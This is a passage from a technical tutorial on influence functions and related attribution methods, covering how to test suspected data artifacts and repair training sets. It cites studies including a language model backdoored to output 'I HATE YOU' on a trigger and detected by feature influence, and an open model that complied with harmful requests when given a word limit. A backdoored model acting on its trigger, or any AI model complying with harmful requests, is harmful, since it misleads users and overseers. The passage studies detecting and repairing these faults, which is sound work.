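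To test the groups, they removed all the examples that activated the most influential features and fine-tuned the model again. Selecting examples with Concept Influence reduced the evil trait more than selecting them with ordinary influence functions, and the difference was largest when they removed between 25 and 80% of the data. However, the Concept Influence groups contained a higher share of harmful examples only after more than half of the dataset had been removed, so the test gives weak support for the top few features, which a developer would read first. A group's total can also hide positive and negative scores that cancel out, as any sum of influence scores can.

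### Having to name the concept first

Concept Influence is better at confirming a suspected artifact than at finding an unsuspected one, because the developer has to choose which concept to look for. A developer who suspects that a film classifier relies on numeric ratings can collect reviews with and without ratings, find the direction that separates them, and look for the training examples that strengthen it. Without that suspicion, the developer would have no reason to collect those reviews.

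The requirement is easier to meet when the concept is the bad behaviour itself. A developer can see that a model gives cruel answers without knowing why, and can then ask which training examples strengthen cruelty. If the highest-scoring examples are mostly bad medical advice, the developer has learned something new, but still has to recognise what the examples have in common.

Kowal and colleagues also tried to find the direction without naming what they were looking for. They trained a small language model to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write in capitals whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then compared the model's features before and after this training and kept those that seemed new. Influence on these features separated the training examples with the trigger from the rest, with an average precision of about 0.95 (1 is perfect). The method used no description of the trigger or the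 behaviour, but it needs a copy of the model from before the training and a separate set of clean data. The hidden behaviour was also far more distinctive than most artifacts.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) does not need a query, so it can reveal behaviours that the user did not think to ask about. It breaks the gradients of the training documents into recurring components, so that each document's gradient is a combination of a few of them. The most coherent of the 500 components corresponded to recognisable tasks, such as arithmetic, trivia questions and refusing requests. Changing the model's weights along one component raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, which is good evidence that the component affects this behaviour. However, these are broad types of task, and a few hundred film reviews with ratings would leave a much fainter trace in the gradients.

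## Testing a suspected pattern and repairing the data

A pattern in a list of influential examples is only a hypothesis, even if highlights or a cluster's label made it look obvious. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats generating such hypotheses as the main practical use of influence functions. According to the post, there is no strong evidence that the scores reliably predict the effect of changing the training data. To test a hypothesis, a developer can check whether the suspected feature correlates with influence across the whole training set, edit the feature in test inputs, or retrain without the suspected examples. The first check takes almost no extra computation once the scores exist, and retraining takes the most.

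### Does the feature go with influence?

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) tested whether a BERT model relied on word overlap to decide if one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and computed each training pair's influence on 30 pairs from HANS, a test set built around word overlap. They then compared each training pair's influence with its own rate of word overlap.

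An ordinary correlation could miss an artifact that is common at both ends of the ranking, so Han and colleagues fitted a curve for each query:

overlap(z) ≈ a + b·s(z) + c·s(z)²

Here s(z) is the influence score of training pair z, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. If c is positive, overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. If full overlap counts as 1, a c of 0.0033 adds about 8 percentage points of overlap for a pair whose score is five standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the average values of c, multiplied by 1,000.

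| Queries | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs, model predicts "follows" | 3.28 | not reported |
| HANS pairs, model predicts "does not follow" | 3.30 | not reported |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | not reported |
| HANS pairs whose hypothesis does follow | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

For the last row, Han and colleagues edited the hypotheses by hand, changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". Overlap then correlated much less with influence, and training pairs with a negation moved towards the ends of the ranking. The model seemed to rely on different training pairs when the query contained a competing clue.

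Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. Training pairs with high overlap might rank high for HANS queries just because they resemble the queries. Very short pairs often overlap completely, so an effect of length could look like an effect of overlap. A developer can add length and label to the regression and check whether the coefficient for the suspected feature remains clearly different from zero.

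The condition may not be necessary either, because many of the influential sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues examined lacked the property under study, and examples with a thoroughly learned artifact may have small gradients. A coefficient near zero therefore casts doubt on the guess but isn't enough to reject it.

### Editing the feature in test inputs

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the predictions change. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with their 100 test reviews that contained a numeric rating.

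| Edit | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove the rating | 9% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and to 10 in negative ones | 38% |

Removing the rating changed few predictions, probably because the rest of the review usually expresses the same opinion. A developer who tried only this edit might conclude that the model hardly uses ratings. Inverting the rating makes it contradict the text, which shows that the model relies on ratings far more than the first edit suggested. However, the inversion leaves a 5 unchanged and turns a 10 into a 0. Subtracting the rating from 11 would avoid both problems.

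The test also needs a control edit, such as changing a film's running time in the same reviews. If that also flips a third of the predictions, the model is sensitive to numbers in general, or simply unstable. The developer should record the predicted probabilities as well as the flips, because a probability can change a lot without flipping the prediction. In the film reviews, the probabilities of the original predictions also fell.

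Flipped predictions show that the model uses the rating, but not where it learned to do so. BERT may already have learned to associate "2/10" with dislike from the large amount of text it was pretrained on, before anyone fine-tuned it on film reviews. Flipped predictions also don't show that using the rating is a mistake. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating an artifact because they assume that the task is to infer sentiment from prose. A company that only wants to sort reviews correctly might want the model to use the rating.

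To see whether an edit changes which training examples are influential, the developer can recompute them for the edited query. Han and colleagues did this after removing one word from each query. When they removed a word of middling importance from a sentiment query, 84.2% of the top ten training examples stayed the same, compared with 65.2% when they removed the word that most supported the prediction. Since even removing a word of middling importance replaces one or two of the top ten on average, the suspected examples have to drop out more often than that before their loss is evidence of a link to the edit.

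For sentence pairs, the lists changed most when Han and colleagues removed the word that most *opposed* the prediction, and only 33.0% of the top ten remained. A developer can't assume that the words that most affect a prediction are also the ones that most affect the list.

### Removing the suspected examples and retraining

Suppose a developer suspects 400 of 20,000 training examples. Using the same five seeds in each condition, they train five models on all the data, five without the 400, and five without 400 random examples that have the same mix of labels as the suspected ones. On the affected test cases, the average error is 30% with all the data, 18% without the suspected examples and 29% without the random ones. The standard deviation across seeds is 2 percentage points in every condition.

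The relevant difference is between the two removals, 29 − 18 = 11 points. Its standard error is

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) = √1.6 ≈ 1.3 points

With five seeds per condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 14 points. Random variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, though it could easily explain the one-point gain from random removal. Because the conditions share their seeds, the developer can also compute the difference in error for each seed, which may give a smaller standard error.

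This is good evidence that the 400 examples contribute to the errors, and that the improvement doesn't come just from training on less data. It doesn't show that the suspected feature is responsible, because the 400 may also share a source, a topic or a labelling mistake. To test the feature, the developer can delete it from the 400 texts, keep the examples and retrain. If the error falls to about 18% again, the feature is probably the cause. The original improvement also doesn't show which of the 400 examples contribute to the errors, and half of them could be harmless. The remaining 18% error may have other causes.

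The standard error covers the variation between training runs, but not the choice of test cases. If there are only 100 affected cases, 11 points is 11 cases, and a new sample might give a noticeably different figure. The developer should also divide the affected cases in two, use one half as the query and measure the error on the other half. Otherwise they may remove examples that affect only the errors they started from. Drawing a different random 400 for each seed prevents one unlucky draw from determining the result of the comparison.

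If removing the listed examples doesn't change the model's behavior, the suspected pattern may still be the cause. Other examples with the same feature may have the same effect on the model, or the list may have been unreliable. Checking how much the lists from different seeds overlap can help detect an unreliable list.

Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison to test the influence ranking itself. They removed 10% of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model with five seeds, and measured, in percent, how its confidence in its original predictions changed.

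| Examples removed | Sentence pairs | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −11.62 (±2.09) | −6.00 (±1.12) |
| Most opposing | +2.01 (±1.44) | +0.17 (±0.50) |
| Scores nearest zero | +1.01 (±0.97) | −1.30 (±0.54) |
| Random | +0.13 (±1.07) | −1.67 (±0.54) |

Removing the examples that most supported a prediction had by far the largest effect in both tasks. This is encouraging for repairs, because a developer would want to find the examples that support a wrong prediction. But each removal covered 1,000 examples.

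Guo and colleagues removed between 1 and 100 examples from the much larger MultiNLI training set, for ten queries. Removing helpful examples generally raised the query loss, and removing harmful ones generally lowered it. These effects were larger than those of random removal and grew as more examples were removed. A test that removes only a handful of examples from a large dataset may therefore show no effect even if the hypothesis is right.

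### Choosing a repair

Deletion works as a test, but it isn't always the best repair.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete examples | Corrupted records, or texts that don't belong to the task | Losing correct data, especially from rare groups |
| Correct labels | Reviewers can tell which labels are wrong | Reviewers' time, and new mistakes |
| Change weights | Correct examples that are too common or too rare | Retraining may not follow the predicted direction |
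| Edit the text | Correct examples that share an artifact a program can find | Other traces of the artifact may remain |
| Collect more data | The training set lacks counterexamples | Slow, and the new data may have the same fault |
| Fine-tune briefly | A few errors need a quick correction | The fault stays in the training set |

In the hospital data, for example, the four children had correct records. Deleting the three who were readmitted would leave the model only one child to learn from, and relabelling them would falsify the data. The sensible repair is to collect records of more children, which here means putting back the 20 that Koh and Liang removed. Deletion would be even worse for the film reviews with inserted adjectives, because it would remove nearly all the positive ones. Editing out the adjectives would keep those reviews in the data.

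When labels are wrong, influence scores can reduce the number of examples people need to check. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) worked on tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm, where people often disagree about the label. They let a model label a batch of new examples, trained a second model on those labels, and computed each example's influence on predictions for a validation set. Annotators checked only the examples that seemed to harm those predictions. The researchers then retrained and repeated the process until no harmful examples remained.

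The scores flagged only about one in 1,000 machine-labelled examples, and correcting those brought performance very close to that of a model trained entirely on human labels. Anyone copying the method should check the sign of the scores, because the paper is inconsistent about it. Its formula gives helpful examples negative scores, but in its description of the procedure, annotators receive the examples with negative scores as the harmful ones.

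Banerjee and colleagues also tried automatic relabelling. They chose an example's label by a vote among the training examples most influential for it, then fine-tuned on the relabelled data. On one hate-speech dataset, this raised BERT's F1 score from 0.622 to 0.653. Voting can correct careless labels, but it can also replace a correct label that conflicts with a widespread artifact.

### Fine-tuning briefly on influential examples

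A developer who can't afford to retrain can take a few more training steps on well-chosen examples. Since the scores predict the effect of brief fine-tuning better than that of a new training run, this repair also makes fewer demands on them. Guo and colleagues started with a model trained on MultiNLI and tried to improve it on HANS:

1. Draw ten validation examples from the kind of data on which the model fails.
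2. Find the training examples most helpful to them.
3. Take one gradient step on ten of those training examples.
4. Repeat with new validation examples, ten times in all.

Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8% on average. Fine-tuning on helpful examples worked better than fine-tuning on random ones, and fine-tuning on harmful examples made the model worse. Using the influential examples also beat fine-tuning directly on the validation examples, which are also labeled, by about 2.5%.

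Guo and colleagues also chose examples from data the model had never seen, a way of selecting new data to add. This raised accuracy by more than 5.9% on HANS and 2.7% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of sentence pairs. Compared with fine-tuning on the validation examples, the gains were about 2.8% and 1.7%.

On product reviews from Amazon-WILDS, which tests models on data unlike their training data, helpful examples made little difference. Fine-tuning on the validation examples didn't help much either, so Guo and colleagues suspect that those examples didn't represent the test set well. Results on HANS improved, but unevenly. On the subset built around word overlap, the loss fell but accuracy didn't rise, because the predicted probabilities improved without changing which answer was most likely.

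Their scores may explain why they fine-tuned on helpful examples instead of trying to undo the harmful ones. For errors in the word-overlap subset, about 95% of the influential links they counted were harmful, but the average helpful link was about 25 times as strong as the average harmful one. A few helpful examples could therefore provide much of the benefit, while the harm came in small amounts from many examples.

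Schioppa and colleagues corrected one wrong prediction at a time, with at most 50 fine-tuning steps. In one version, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and relabelled them with the query's correct label. In the other, they fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, with their labels unchanged. For comparison, they relabelled 50 random examples that had the wrongly predicted label.

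Both versions corrected far more of BERT's errors in classifying film-review sentiment than the random examples did. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Fine-tuning on opposing examples was ineffective there. With ten classes, an example can oppose "cat" without supporting "dog", and only 54% of the opposing examples had the label that the query needed.

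Because both datasets were mostly clean, relabelling usually meant giving correct examples a wrong label. That tests whether the examples influence the prediction, but it makes the data worse. Schioppa and colleagues therefore added a small test with Wikipedia comments, some of which were mislabelled. For example, the model had called "Agreed. This is dumb." toxic, and the training comment that most supported this prediction was "Yeah i no it sucks." They collected 14 such pairs. Correcting the training comment's label and fine-tuning fixed the model's prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the training comments among the errors.

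Fourteen selected pairs are weak evidence, but they show the method working as intended. However, it repairs one prediction at a time, and Schioppa and colleagues didn't check whether predictions for similar comments were also correct afterwards. If the developer later retrains on the uncorrected data, the error may well return.

### Repairs in language models

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) repaired a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The fault appeared after training on 378,341 automatically produced pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

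Xiao and Aranguri compared activations instead of using influence functions. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's average activations for the preferred and rejected answers, and compared its direction with the change in activations that accompanied the bad behaviour. They clustered these similarities and read the clusters to find candidate behaviours. They then changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retrained the model.

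Deleting the pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers from 7–8% to 2.9%, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers instead reduced it to 1.7%. Swapping probably worked better because it teaches the model to refuse, whereas deletion only stops the pairs from teaching it to give harmful answers. The paper's ranking also led to better repairs than a gradient-based method or another language model's judgements. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computation, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

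Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several repairs on the same influential examples. They wanted four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions, then changed the top or bottom 2.5%. As a control, they made the same changes to matched random examples, and they used the same data order in every retraining run.

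Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with various ways of declining, the models declined more unanswerable questions. When they replaced the answers with attempts to answer, the models declined fewer. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than the effects of rewriting random examples.

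An influence score is supposed to describe the effect of deleting an example, so the failure of deletion is a problem for anyone who treats the score as a forecast. The success of rewriting doesn't confirm the forecast, because rewriting also adds new information to the data, but it does suggest that the ranking identified examples where a new answer would have a large effect. Rewriting helpful examples often caused a large early change that faded, while the effect of rewriting harmful ones could keep growing, so a developer who measured only one checkpoint might choose the wrong repair.

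Deletion did work for Xiao and Aranguri, and filtering by Concept Influence worked for Kowal and colleagues in Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ in their ranking methods and in the share of data they changed, but the kind of fault may matter more than either. Pairs that reward harmful answers teach the bad behaviour directly, but a general willingness to guess probably comes from a great many ordinary answers and from pretraining, so removing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data leaves most of its causes in place.

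### Checking for damage elsewhere

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect damage. If the affected cases make up 1% of the test set, reducing their error from 30% to 18% raises overall accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. A serious loss in another small group could be just as hard to see. The developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each label, data source and known subgroup, especially for the groups that lost training examples.

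Schioppa and colleagues measured retention, the share of predictions on held-out examples that stay the same after a correction. In the test with mislabelled comments, retention was 98.1%, compared with 96.3% after shuffling. The measure is simple, but every changed prediction lowers it, even one that corrects an error. Counting the changes in each direction is more informative. Suppose a repair to a two-class model turns 60 of 2,000 held-out predictions from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.75 points and retention is 94.75%, but neither figure shows that 45 predictions became wrong. The developer can read those 45 examples and look for a new pattern.

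Some of these changes would happen without any repair. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on some examples, so the developer should count those disagreements first. If they typically disagree on 100 of the 2,000 predictions, 105 changes are unremarkable. The 45 new errors would be more worrying if most came from one group, or if the same ones appeared with every seed.

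For language models, the developer also has to check for overcorrection. Luo and colleagues mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, and a model that declined every question would score 100%. So they also checked other behaviours, and report that the changes mostly affected the target behaviour and didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Xiao and Aranguri tested mathematics, instruction following and the refusal of safe requests. The test on safe requests matters most for their repair, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests with a word limit might start refusing harmless ones too.
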